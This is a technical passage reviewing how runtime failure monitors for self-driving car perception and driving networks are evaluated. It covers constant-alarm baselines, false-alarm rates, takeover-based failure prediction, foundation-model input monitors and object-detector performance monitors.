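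ThirdEye's result on the extreme set in 2022 looks much like a constant alarm with p = 0.30. Its precision was 30%, its recall 100% and its F3 80%, and these figures hardly changed between one and three seconds before failure. But every monitor with perfect recall and a precision of 30% gets this F3, including a useful one. Suppose that ThirdEye's false-alarm rate on normal laps really was the intended 5%. Its precision would then be

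P = p / (p + 0.05(1 − p))

Setting P to 0.30 gives p = 0.02. With so few failure windows, a constant alarm would score only 17%, so ThirdEye's 80% would be a large improvement. If p was 0.30 instead, ThirdEye did no better than a constant alarm.

Neither paper reports p, and the published totals allow only a rough estimate because p depends on how the teams combined the laps. Grewal and colleagues used 380,717 images from 71 test laps and three normal ones. That is about 5,100 images per lap, or roughly 340 windows of 15 frames. In the 2022 paper, the weather laps averaged between two and three failures each. Comparing the failures from one weather lap with one normal lap gives a p of less than 1%. Pooling all of the roughly 119 weather failures against one normal lap raises p to 26%.

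The lower estimates seem more likely, because the teams set the threshold on normal laps and also counted false alarms there. A monitor that alarmed constantly on those laps would be far from its 5% target. Even so, the number of failure windows and safe windows should appear next to every F3 score. Readers could then calculate the constant alarm's score for themselves. They could also work backwards from a published score F, since a constant alarm matches it when

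p = F / (10 − 9F)

A monitor that always raised an alarm would have beaten ThirdEye's 2024 score of 66% on the extreme set if more than about 16% of the windows preceded a failure.

A second baseline, a monitor that keeps the alarm on throughout every lap that isn't sunny, would be harder to beat on the weather sets. If false alarms come only from sunny laps, this monitor would get 100% for precision, recall and F3. It would match the ensemble of 50 networks on the extreme set without giving any information about when the car will leave the road.

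Some other scores are harder to inflate. Ferreira and colleagues list the share of failures caught when the threshold lets through 95% of safe cases, which compares monitors at the same false-alarm rate. They also list the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes into account the windows where a monitor correctly raises no alarm as well as those where it raises one. By the usual convention, a monitor that always raises an alarm scores zero, however common failures are.

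### From percentages to alarms per hour

A monitor that makes one decision a second makes 3,600 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 5% produces an average of 180 false alarms in an hour of faultless driving. These would often come in runs. If each run lasted ten seconds, the driver would get 18 warnings an hour, and the alarm would be on for three minutes in total.

Precision gets much worse when failures are rare. Suppose that a car would fail once in 100 hours, and that its monitor catches 90% of failures. The monitor then gives an average of 0.9 correct warnings in 100 hours. The table assumes that the monitor keeps this recall at every setting, which is optimistic, because stricter thresholds usually miss more failures:

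| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | False alarms in 100 hours | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 18,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1% | 36 | 3,600 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 360 | 1 in 400 |
| 0.001% | 0.036 | 3.6 | 1 in 5 |

The same monitor at the 5% setting would look much better in a simulator test. With two failures and 340 safe windows, it would average 1.8 correct warnings and 17 false ones, for a precision of about 10%, roughly 2,000 times its precision on the road.

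For half of its alarms to be right on the road, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 111 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was this low would take about 333 hours of normal driving without a false alarm, if each second is treated as independent. The three normal laps in the Udacity data are far too short for that.

How much precision a monitor needs depends on what the car does after an alarm. Passengers may tolerate several false alarms an hour if the car only slows down slightly, but even one a day could be dangerous if it stops in a motorway lane.

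### Scoring what the alarm does to the drive

Precision and recall leave out these consequences. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that include them. The measures compare the original system with a monitored version and with an ideal one whose perception is always correct.

Each version receives a safety return S, the sum of future safety rewards after a prediction, and a mission return M, the sum of future rewards for making progress. Collisions reduce S, and standing still reduces M. Averaged over the test cases, the measures are

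Safety gain = S(monitored) − S(original)

Residual hazard = S(ideal) − S(monitored)

Availability cost = M(original) − M(monitored)

Safety gain is the danger the monitor removes, while residual hazard is the danger that remains. Together they equal the danger in the original system. Availability cost is the progress the car loses because of the monitor. A monitor that constantly raised the alarm and stopped the car could score very well on the first two measures, but its availability cost would be close to the maximum.

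When a classifier's answers are simply right or wrong, safety gain divided by the share of wrong answers is recall, and availability cost divided by the share of right answers is the false-alarm rate. Guerin and colleagues give an example with an image classifier and altered lighting. One monitor, which used the classifier's own features, had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the classifier's error rate, 32.5%. The monitor therefore rejected 23% of the wrong answers (0.074/0.325) and 23% of the right ones (0.154/0.675), so despite its positive safety gain, it was no better at finding errors than random rejection.

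Guerin and colleagues' driving example uses the CARLA simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and an emergency braking system stops the car if the YOLOv5 object detector places a pedestrian in a critical region ahead. The monitor also stops the car if the image has unusually low contrast or if detected objects appear implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scene 53 times for 220 frames each, with faults such as smoke, sun flare, rain and missing pixels.

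They first scored the monitor on how well it detected the object detector's errors, and then on how well it prevented accidents:

| | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting perception errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Preventing accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good by the first standard. The object detector made errors in about 25% of frames, and the monitor caught 76% of those. It raised a false alarm in about 9% of the frames without an error.

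The monitor did much worse by the second standard. It prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. Guerin and colleagues read the combined 0.150 as the share of runs that had an accident without the monitor, which is about eight of the 53. The safety gain therefore comes from about four prevented accidents. This reading is correct only if each accident counts once, but their printed formula would count every frame of a collision.

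Availability fell so far because each run ended with the first alarm. If a monitor alarmed at random in 5% of frames, the car would drive for an average of 19 frames before stopping and would lose about 91% of a 220-frame run. A per-frame false-alarm rate that seems low can therefore leave a car almost unable to drive.

The exact figure of 80% depends on a strict rule that a stopped car could not start again, whereas a real car could do so after checking that the road was clear. The test was lenient in letting the car stop from one frame to the next. With a real braking distance, some of the alarms that prevented accidents in this test would have come too late. The safety score also counts only collisions with the pedestrian, so stopping in front of a following car does not affect the score.

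A false alarm can also reduce safety directly. In another of their examples, a drone makes an emergency landing, and a monitor rejects landing areas that look unsafe. If it rejects a safe area, there may be no other safe one nearby. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when the researchers counted the unsafe areas it rejected, but only 0.108 when they compared where the drone would land with and without the monitor. Such false alarms can make the safety gain negative, but they never lower recall.

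The three measures don't produce a ranking by themselves, because a developer still has to decide how much lost driving time is acceptable for each prevented accident. The results also apply only to the monitor, perception network and driving conditions tested. Guerin and colleagues write that the same kind of monitor may perform differently with another network or in another setting.

The Udacity recordings can't provide these measures for SelfOracle and ThirdEye, because an alarm has no effect on a lap that is already over. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a simulator can run the same scenario with and without a monitor. For a fair comparison, both monitors would need the same fallback, and the ranking could depend on which fallback is used. If the car only slows down, ThirdEye's earlier warnings might outweigh its extra false alarms on the mutant laps, but if the car stops for good,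 SelfOracle's longer stretches without an alarm could matter more.

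## Learning from human takeovers on public roads

Most of the monitors described so far were calibrated on laps driven in sunny weather and tested on simulated crashes. Crashes on public roads are too rare to train on, so researchers have instead used moments when a driving network's output differed from what a human driver did, or when a safety driver took over from an automated car.

### Predicting disagreement with the human driver

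Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used the first substitute. They had about 150,000 short recordings of human driving in Switzerland, with front-camera video, speed and steering-wheel angle. They divided the recordings into three equal parts and trained a driving network on the first to predict the human's speed and steering. They trained a second network, the failure predictor, using the errors the driving network made on the second part, and kept the third for testing. The first part would have given the failure predictor too few errors to learn from, because networks do unusually well on their own training data.

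Both networks receive the current camera frame and three earlier ones, a quarter of a second apart, along with recent speeds and steering angles. The failure predictor classifies the scene as safe or hazardous. During training, a scene counts as hazardous if, at any moment in the next two seconds,

|human angle − predicted angle| ≥ Tₐ or |human speed − predicted speed| ≥ Tₛ

The team tried three pairs of thresholds, from 5° and 2 km/h to 10° and 5 km/h. To score the predictor, they gave a human the scenes it rated most hazardous and counted the driving network's remaining errors. Their baseline handed control to the human at regular intervals, so it avoided about a quarter of the errors when the human drove a quarter of the time.

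They report a "safety gain" over this baseline that reaches 350% when the human drives 40% of the time. This can't mean 350% more errors avoided, because the baseline already avoids 40% of them. The figures do make sense if safety is the inverse of the number of errors that remain. On that reading, the predictor avoided the following shares of errors:

| Thresholds | Human drives 10% | Human drives 25% | Human drives 40% |
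|---|---|---|---|
| 5° and 2 km/h | 16% | 37% | 56% |
| 7° and 3 km/h | 27% | 54% | 72% |
| 10° and 5 km/h | 41% | 70% | 87% |

The predictor also did better than Monte Carlo dropout on the same driving network. Hecker and colleagues suggest that the strictest thresholds gave the weakest results because of noise in the recorded driving. This is plausible because turning the steering wheel by 5° turns the front wheels by only about a third of a degree in a typical car.

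Many of these errors would not have endangered anyone. Like PilotNet, the driving network had no route information, which partly explains why it made more errors at junctions.

The survey *Is it Safe to Drive?* (2018) objects that labels of this kind depend heavily on the driving model and barely explain what makes a scene hazardous. Hecker and colleagues intended the labels to depend on the model, because they wanted a warning about one particular network. They accept the second objection, and left explanations such as "road getting too narrow" for future work.

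### Ten seconds before each takeover

Christopher Kuhn and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich worked with BMW on the second substitute. They trained monitors on disengagements, the moments when the safety driver takes control or the automated system hands it back. Their first study, *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used the car's motion and the number of objects it detected. Kuhn's doctoral dissertation, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), gives the fullest account of the work.

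BMW's development cars drove themselves on city streets and motorways around Munich for six months, in sun, rain, snow and fog. Researchers extracted 2,549 disengagements from the recordings and labelled the ten seconds before each one as failure. They then drew the same number of ten-second clips at random from undisturbed driving. The 5,098 clips add up to the dataset's reported 14 hours of driving, half of which leads up to a takeover.

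Kuhn and colleagues used 80% of the clips for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. The test set had 255 takeovers and 255 normal clips. They do not state whether clips from the same drive could be in both the training and test sets. If they could, or if several takeovers happened at the same roadworks, a monitor could score well by memorising places.

### What the car does, sees and plans

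The simplest monitor uses speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and rate of turn, each recorded ten times a second. An LSTM network classifies each three-second stretch as success or failure. The monitor then averages its last three seconds of predictions, so that a bump in the road doesn't set off an alarm. Accuracy was 78.2% with three-second stretches, compared with 69.5% for one second and 74.2% for five. On average, the car started to slow down about six seconds before a takeover.

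The camera monitor uses four greyscale images taken one second apart. It subtracts each image from the next, which mostly removes the static parts of the scene and leaves the moving ones. The three difference images become the three colour channels of a single picture. ResNet50, an image classifier already trained on everyday photographs, assigns the picture a probability of failure. The team retrained only the last ten layers of ResNet50, because 2,549 takeovers are few examples for a large network.

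A third monitor, which the team introduced in *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, uses the car's planned paths. Ten times a second, the BMW system planned the car's path for the next three seconds as 30 points. If the system fails to settle on a way past an obstacle, the planned path may switch from left to right and back while the car is still driving straight ahead. In one recorded example, the system repeatedly planned a lane change, abandoned it and planned to stop, and the safety driver took over.

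The planned paths also curved more before a takeover, with curvature rising from about 25° in normal driving to over 45° in the last four seconds before a disengagement. These figures are probably sums of 28 small angles along the path. The printed formula averages the angles instead, but a path with an average of 25° would turn through almost two full circles in three seconds.

Curvature and path length alone were not enough for a good monitor. A classifier that used them for one plan at a time had an AUROC of 0.72, and an LSTM that tracked them across successive plans reached 0.78. The LSTM that learned directly from the planned points reached 0.87.

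The team combined the monitors by averaging their probabilities. For example, if the state, trajectory and camera monitors give 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.6. The alarm goes off if the average stays above 0.5. Learning different weights for the three monitors did not noticeably improve accuracy. An earlier article, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information*, combined only two monitors.

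| Monitor | Average accuracy | AUROC | Takeovers caught 7 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | 78.8% | 0.852 | Over 75% |
| Planned trajectories | 79.6% | 0.872 | More than vehicle state |
| Camera | 85.1% | 0.915 | Over 82% |
| State and camera | 88.2% | 0.953 | No figure given |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | Over 86% |

The accuracy and AUROC figures come from a slightly larger dataset with 2,624 takeovers. The seven-second figures for vehicle state and camera come from the original dataset.

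Kuhn gives exact figures only for seven seconds before the takeover and plots the other lead times as curves. The trajectory monitor did better than the state monitor until about three seconds before the takeover, and slightly worse after that, when the car's hesitation had begun to affect its motion. The combined monitor stayed close to 90% throughout. It beat state and camera together by 0.9 percentage points, or about five clips out of 510, which could easily be chance.

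Seven seconds may still be too short. Kuhn cites a simulator study by Merat and colleagues in which drivers who had not been watching the road took up to 40 seconds to regain full control.

### Hard places or developing trouble?

The combined monitor's accuracy hardly depends on lead time. If it were detecting trouble as it develops, it should do better closer to the event, when a car about to misjudge a gap would show more signs of it than seven seconds earlier. The monitor may instead be responding to the type of road, which stays much the same for the whole clip.

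The team chose the normal clips at random, which makes this explanation more likely. Random clips include plenty of fast, uneventful driving, while takeovers tend to happen at low speed in complicated places. Kuhn found that the state monitor had learned to associate low speed with failure. It was wrong most often about normal clips with unusually slow driving and takeovers at unusually high speed. The camera monitor also seemed sensitive to speed. In the few examples Kuhn shows, the image classifiers focused on traffic lights, nearby cars and a crane at a construction site.

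The trajectory monitor's results are partial evidence against this explanation, because average speed was almost the same whether its predictions were right or wrong. A better test would compare each takeover with clips of the car passing the same spot at a similar speed without a takeover. A map of earlier takeovers would also be a useful baseline. If the map did as well as the neural networks, the networks would be adding little beyond identifying difficult places.

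Recognising a difficult junction early has some value because the driver could start paying attention before reaching it. But the alarm would also go off the many times the car crosses the junction without trouble.

The balanced test understates the share of alarms that would be false in ordinary driving, where takeovers are rarer. At seven seconds, the combined monitor had a false-alarm rate of just under 15%. If a car needed one takeover an hour, the monitor would raise about 54 false alarms over that hour's 360 ten-second stretches and an average of 0.86 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 60 would be correct.

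### Monitors that learn only from normal driving

Kuhn compared these monitors with two that learn from undisturbed driving and need no takeovers. The first, from Fridman and colleagues, trains a separate network to steer from camera images and raises an alarm when that network's steering differs from the car's. The second is a deep ensemble of five such networks and uses their disagreement as its score.

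| Monitor | Learns from takeovers | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from a second steering network | No | 56.6% | 0.578 |
| Ensemble of five steering networks | No | 63.1% | 0.635 |
| Vehicle state | Yes | 78.2% | 0.846 |
| Camera | Yes | 83.6% | 0.917 |

Random guessing would give 50%, and seven seconds before a takeover the ensemble did no better than that.

Fridman and colleagues had reported that their method was 90% accurate five seconds before disengagements of Tesla's Autopilot. The same idea was only 57% accurate on the BMW data. This may be partly because Autopilot was driving on motorways, where a large difference in steering is probably a clearer sign of trouble than in a city. Fridman's team also had much more data to train the steering network.

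The comparison favours the monitors that learned from takeovers, because they trained on about 2,000 examples from the same cars and roads as the test, while the ensemble measured the uncertainty of five networks that never drove the BMW. The ensemble's uncertainty about its own steering could be low even while BMW's software struggled to plan a lane change. Kuhn didn't test an autoencoder like SelfOracle, so the results don't show how well a measure of how unfamiliar an image is would have performed.

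Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, made a more even comparison, although they predicted map errors instead of takeovers. They used recorded road data to monitor LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from seven cameras. A frame counted as a failure if the predicted lanes were, on average, more than half a metre from the true ones. They left out frames with no matching lanes, which are the worst failures.

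Two kinds of monitor used the same latent features. One learned which features were common in the training data, without using any failures, and gave unusual ones a high score. The other learned from labelled errors and had a higher AUROC than the first, at 0.753 compared with 0.679 using features from the camera images, and 0.773 compared with 0.729 using features from the network's view of the road from above.

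Labelled failures therefore helped here too, but much less than in Kuhn's comparison. Kuhn's gap may be larger partly because the ensemble was a poor match for the car it was supposed to monitor. Advani and colleagues also found that a planner's output and the vehicle's state predict planning errors well, as one would expect from the BMW results.

### What a takeover records

A takeover shows that a person or program decided the automated system should stop driving, not that the car would have crashed. Kuhn accepts that many of these situations would have ended safely. A cautious safety driver may take over at every set of roadworks, and a monitor trained on those takeovers learns the driver's habits as well as the car's weaknesses.

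A driver may also miss a danger that resolves itself, so a dangerous stretch of driving can end up among the normal clips. Or the driver may react late, which distorts the lead time because Kuhn measures it from the takeover. If a driver takes over one second before a likely collision, a warning seven seconds before the takeover comes eight seconds before the collision. If the takeover was unnecessary, there is no collision to measure from.

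In an automatic disengagement, the car itself hands control back to the driver. It can do this when another vehicle is too close, when its confidence in a detected object is too low, or when its sensor data is poor. A monitor that predicts these disengagements is partly predicting when the car's own safety checks will trigger. That may give the driver more time, but it adds less protection than predicting the cases those checks would miss. The team trained on manual and automatic disengagements together, and Kuhn suggests separating them in future work because manual takeovers are more critical for safety.

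Some takeovers have no cause that a monitor could detect seven seconds ahead. If a pedestrian steps into the road without warning, a monitor can at most recognise a place where that is likely.

### One fleet, one region

The monitors also depend on the cars that produced the takeovers. After a software update, the team would need more test drives to replace outdated failure labels and find examples of any new weaknesses. BMW has a large fleet of development cars for this. According to TUM (2021), every critical situation on a test drive becomes a new training example for all the cars, but the monitor can only predict situations of a kind it has seen before.

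Even the simplest monitor may have learned a pattern that doesn't hold in other countries. Before takeovers, the BMWs moved to the left more than in normal driving, which Kuhn links to the difficulty of left turns at German junctions. In Britain or Japan, where cars drive on the left, the turn across oncoming traffic is to the right, so the same monitor could associate the wrong direction with takeovers.

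## Carrying a monitor to other datasets, weather and places

Any monitor can stop working properly when a car goes somewhere new, as the BMW monitors might in Britain or Japan. The monitor's scores may no longer be higher before failures than during safe driving. Or they may still be higher before failures but rise everywhere, so that the old threshold flags some safe driving as dangerous.

A general rise in a monitor's scores is enough to make its alarm useless. Suppose the scores in normal driving follow a normal distribution, and 5% of them are above the alarm threshold. If a new city raises every score by one standard deviation, 26% of safe moments will set off the alarm. If it raises them by two, 64% will. The AUROC won't change if the scores before failures rise by the same amount, so a good AUROC in the new city doesn't mean the old threshold still works there.

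Perception researchers can study both problems with public datasets. These contain labelled images from different cities, countries and kinds of weather, so researchers can fit a monitor to one dataset and test it on another.

### Measuring familiarity with a pretrained model

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested monitors that, like SelfOracle, check only the camera image. SelfOracle's autoencoder learns only from the driving network's training images, but Keser and colleagues built theirs on vision foundation models, large networks trained on so many kinds of images that their features are useful for many other tasks.

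The image-processing part of the foundation model, called the encoder, turns each normal image into a list of at least several hundred numbers. A density model learns which lists are common. On the road, the monitor encodes each new image and raises an alarm if the density model rates it as unlikely. This works without retraining the encoder or having access to the network that the monitor protects.

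The team compared 19 versions of four encoders:

- CLIP learned to match images with text, using 400 million pairs from the internet.
- DINO learned from the ImageNet collection of photographs without using the labels.
- DINOv2 learned in a similar way from a larger collection.
- Grounding DINO learned to find objects that match a written description.

They combined these with five density methods. The simplest measures the average cosine similarity between the new image's features f* and the features fᵢ of the n training images:

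c = (1/n) · Σ (f* · fᵢ) / (‖f*‖ ‖fᵢ‖)

Keser and colleagues consider this too slow for a car because it compares each new image with every training image. But rearranging the sum gives exactly the same answer with one comparison per new image. The developers scale each fᵢ to length one and average the results, and the car stores that average and compares each new image with it. The team's own faster method differs slightly because it averages the features without scaling them first.

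A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal features. A Gaussian mixture describes them as several overlapping clusters and computes how likely a new image is under the combined clusters. With 768 features, each cluster has almost 300,000 parameters, so the team chose the number of clusters with a criterion that penalises complexity.

The most elaborate method is a normalising flow. It learns a reversible transformation g that turns the features of normal images into numbers with a standard normal distribution. The log-density of an image with features f is then

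log p(f) = log N(g(f)) + log |det J|

N is the density of the standard normal distribution, and J is the matrix of derivatives of g, which corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the features. Suppose there is only one feature, with mean zero and standard deviation 2 in normal images. The flow learns to halve it, so a value of 1 becomes 0.5 and a value of 8 becomes 4. The log-densities differ by (4² − 0.5²)/2, or about 7.9, so the density for an image with value 8 is roughly 2,600 times lower than for one with value 1.

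### New objects, fog and another country

For most tests, the normal images came from Cityscapes, which covers 50 cities, and the unusual images came from other datasets. Some of these contain new objects, such as lost cargo on the road or objects that a generative model painted into Cityscapes scenes. Others change the appearance of the scene with artificial fog, rain or lens flare. ACDC has photographs of real fog, night, rain and snow, along with clear-weather photographs of the same places. For the ACDC tests, the team fitted the monitors to the clear-weather photographs. Two more datasets, including the Indian Driving Dataset, combine new objects with a new appearance.

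Keser and colleagues set each threshold so that 95% of normal images pass. The table shows the share of unusual images that also pass, which means the monitor misses them. A monitor that raised alarms at random would miss 95% of unusual images.

| Unusual images | Grounding DINO with a flow | CLIP with a Gaussian mixture | DINOv2 with a Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real lost objects | 16% | 23% | 52% |
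| Painted-in objects | 2% | 53% | 74% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 76% | 92% |
| Heavy artificial fog | 0% | 26% | 84% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 62% | 88% |
| Artificial rain | 0% | 1% | 56% |
| Real fog | 8% | 6% | 69% |
| Real night | 2% | 13% | 48% |
| Real rain | 35% | 26% | 83% |
| Real snow | 4% | 5% | 62% |
| Indian roads | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are for one version of each encoder. Grounding DINO with a flow was the best combination overall. An older type of DINO encoder with a Gaussian mixture was among the worst, missing 94% of the painted-in objects, about as many as random alarms would.

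The density method can matter as much as the encoder. The same version of Grounding DINO missed 2% of the painted-in objects with a flow and 83% with average similarity. But using a flow with CLIP raised its misses on real lost objects from 23% to 37%.

DINOv2's low scores are surprising because it is the newer model and its training data included images from Cityscapes and ACDC. The scores may be low because its features change little when only the weather changes. That would help a network recognise a car in fog but make the features less useful for detecting the fog.

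The team also tested seven existing monitors on DeepLabV3+, a network that assigns a category to every pixel. One of them, GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, had an AUROC of 0.99 in artificial rain and 0.98 in heavy fog, but 0.80 with real lost objects and 0.45 with painted-in ones. A developer who tested it only in bad weather would have thought it almost perfect and missed that it was no better than chance at detecting painted-in objects.

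Broader training did not help with every kind of change either. The team compared CLIP's ResNet-50 with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using a Gaussian mixture for both. CLIP's version had a higher AUROC for real lost objects (0.90 vs. 0.76) but a lower one in heavy fog (0.85 vs. 0.92).

Autoencoders did badly in this benchmark. The best version missed 56% of the images with real lost objects, and every version missed at least 81% of those with artificial rain. These results don't apply directly to SelfOracle, because Keser and colleagues used the autoencoder's compressed code as the features for a density model, whereas SelfOracle measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the image.

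### What else differs between two datasets

Some of the best scores may come from detecting a change of dataset instead of unusual objects. In the test with lost objects, every normal image came from Cityscapes and every unusual one from Lost and Found. Keser and colleagues chose Lost and Found because its German streets look similar, but the monitor could still pick up small differences in the streets or image processing. Lost and Found images with nothing on the road would be a useful control. If they also set off the alarm, the monitor would be responding to the dataset, not the objects.

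The painted-in objects have a similar problem, since a generative model may leave traces around them that real obstacles don't have. This could be one reason Grounding DINO with a flow missed only 2% of the painted-in objects but 16% of the real ones. The ACDC tests are better controlled because their clear and bad-weather photographs show the same places.

The benchmark also leaves out familiar kinds of object that look different or are in an unusual situation, which Ferreira and colleagues discuss separately. Their examples are an overturned truck and, for a detector trained in summer, pedestrians in winter clothes. Cleaning up the image doesn't help in these cases because nothing is wrong with it.

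A developer would have to choose one of the 95 combinations of encoder and density method before knowing what conditions the car will meet. One combination did best on the benchmark's test images, but CLIP did better in real rain. Speed could also affect the choice, since on a data-centre graphics card this version of Grounding DINO processed about 16 full-size images a second and the fastest version of CLIP about 64.

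### A constant alarm on Indian roads

The monitor missed 0% of the Indian images because it raised the alarm on practically every one. If a car with this monitor and threshold moved from Germany to India, the alarm would be on nearly all the time. It would correctly indicate that the car was somewhere new, but it wouldn't help determine when the car should slow down.

The scores could still be useful with a new threshold if the most unfamiliar Indian images also caused the most errors. Keser and colleagues tested this by training DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes, running it on the Indian images, and keeping only the images that Grounding DINO and the flow rated as most familiar. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union. For each category, this divides the number of pixels the network labelled correctly by the number that belong to the category in either its output or the true labels.

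| Indian images kept | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|
| All | 43.6% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% |

Accuracy rose as the filter became stricter, so the scores carried some information about errors, but the gain was modest. If the measure were a simple average over images, the least familiar quarter would score about 40% and the most familiar quarter 49%. Even the familiar images therefore had many errors, and the car would have to hand over control for three quarters of the drive to gain less than six percentage points. Keser and colleagues note that their test assumes a perfect backup for every image the monitor rejects.

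### Predicting when an object detector will do badly

A monitor can also learn directly which images lead to errors. Rahman and co-authors did this for object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each car or pedestrian. The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is mean average precision, which combines how many objects it finds with how many of its boxes are right. A car can't compute this while driving because it has no true labels to check its detections against.

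*Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) presents a monitor that uses an object detector's latent features to predict its accuracy on each image. During development, the monitor learns from labelled images to recognise when accuracy falls below a critical level. During driving, it can then raise an alarm and withhold the detector's results. A related monitor by the same group predicts accuracy over a sliding window of images.

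Yatbaz and colleagues also use latent features. One of their monitors is a classifier trained on the last layer of the detector's backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. Another first suppresses the weaker activations in that layer. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) compared both with their own monitor, which combines four layers and learns how much weight to give each.

Keser and Knoll trained the monitors on frames labelled as errors if the detector had missed at least one vehicle or person. They did not use mean average precision for the labels because averaging over categories can hide a single missed pedestrian. They tested two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN, on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger dataset with more varied weather and lighting. The table shows the AUROC:

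| Monitor reads | DETR, KITTI | DETR, BDD100K | Faster R-CNN, KITTI | Faster R-CNN, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence scores | 0.854 | 0.798 | 0.735 | 0.701 |
| Last layer | 0.891 | 0.774 | 0.793 | 0.697 |
| Last layer, weak activations suppressed | 0.887 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.699 |
| Four layers | 0.912 | 0.805 | 0.842 | 0.716 |

Keser and Knoll trained a new detector and a new monitor for each dataset, but all the monitors still did worse on BDD100K. On KITTI, the last layer had a higher AUROC than confidence scores by 0.04 to 0.06, while on BDD100K it had a slightly lower one with both detectors. A method's usefulness can therefore change between datasets even when its developers retrain both the detector and the monitor.

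One possible reason is that the four-layer monitor for Faster R-CNN learned different layer weights on each dataset. The second layer had the largest weight on KITTI, at 0.50, while the third had the largest on BDD100K, at 0.67. Keser and Knoll suggest that deeper layers are more reliable when weather and lighting vary a lot. A monitor that kept its KITTI weights on BDD100K would rely most on a layer that is less useful there, although they did not test this.

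Transfer is also harder if a frame counts as an error whenever the detector misses at least one object. If a detector misses each object with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, it misses at least one in 14% of frames with three objects and in 54% of frames with fifteen. The share of error frames would therefore be much higher in a city centre than in the quiet streets where a monitor was trained, even if the detector were just as good at finding each object. The monitor could also score well mainly by recognising crowded scenes.

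Labels differ between datasets too. In some KITTI frames where the monitor predicted an error but the labels showed none, Keser and Knoll found that the labels had left out distant vehicles or a bicycle. If another dataset labels distant cars more thoroughly, the same detector will have more recorded misses there, even though it is no less reliable.

### Training on two datasets and testing on a third

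A stricter test appears in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), which presents the sliding-window monitor. Its test dataset differs from both of the datasets used in development, which the paper calls primary and secondary. These are presumably the ones that trained the detector and the monitor. The table shows how many positive cases, presumably stretches of poor detection, the monitor caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%, using features from the RetinaNet detector:

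| Primary dataset | Secondary dataset | Test dataset | Monitor | Better baseline | Weaker baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD | KITTI | Waymo | 87.5% | 22.8% | 15.7% |
| BDD | Waymo | KITTI | 95.3% | 38.0% | 8.0% |
| KITTI | BDD | Waymo | 91.5% | 57.6% | 21.4% |
| KITTI | Waymo | BDD | 88.9% | 70.8% | 13.3% |

These are good results for an unfamiliar dataset. Swapping the roles of BDD and KITTI changed the monitor's result on Waymo by only four percentage points. The better baseline varied much more, from 23% to 71%.

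The task may be easier than it looks. Accuracy over a window of images changes more slowly than accuracy in a single image, so a monitor can do well by recognising a difficult stretch of road. A detector may also perform very poorly on long runs of images from a new dataset, and these are easier to recognise than an occasional missed pedestrian.

The 5% false-alarm rate also refers to the test dataset. To get exactly that rate in a new place, a developer would need labelled images from there. A threshold chosen on the old datasets could produce many more false alarms in the new place, or catch many fewer failures, and the figures in the table would not reflect this.

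Two results on KITTI need checking because they can't both come from a single ROC curve. The monitor caught 95.3% of positive cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it should need a rate of no more than 5% to catch 95%, but the same paper gives 10.9%. The figures could be averages over several runs.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Monitors that measure familiarity are trained without examples of errors, so how well they catch errors depends on how closely unfamiliar images and wrong answers overlap. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the training distribution from the model's "scope", the inputs on which the network is correct. The scope depends on the network, so retraining will move some inputs in or out of it even if the dataset stays the same.

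One of their examples uses an image classifier and photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier is 93.7% accurate on the original test images and 80.4% accurate after a moderate increase in brightness. With 1,000 images of each kind, the results would be:

| | Network correct | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (original) | 937 | 63 |
| Unfamiliar (brightened) | 804 | 196 |

A perfect OOD detector would flag every brightened image and none of the originals. It would catch 196 of the 259 errors, a recall of 76%, but also reject 804 correct answers, so its precision would be only 19.6%. Better detection of brightened images couldn't improve either figure.

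With stronger brightening, the classifier's accuracy falls to 37.9%. The same perfect detector would then have a recall of 91% and a precision of 62%. It would look like a much better error monitor, although only the classifier's accuracy had changed.

Recall also depends on how often unfamiliar images occur. If a share u of images is unfamiliar, and the network is wrong on a share a of the unfamiliar images and a share b of the familiar ones, a perfect OOD detector has

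recall = ua / (ua + (1 − u)b)

In the table, u is 0.5, a is 0.196 and b is 0.063. If only one image in ten were brightened, recall would fall from 76% to 26%, because most errors would then occur on familiar images. Moving a car from a rainy region to a dry one could cause the same drop, even if the monitor and driving network did not change.

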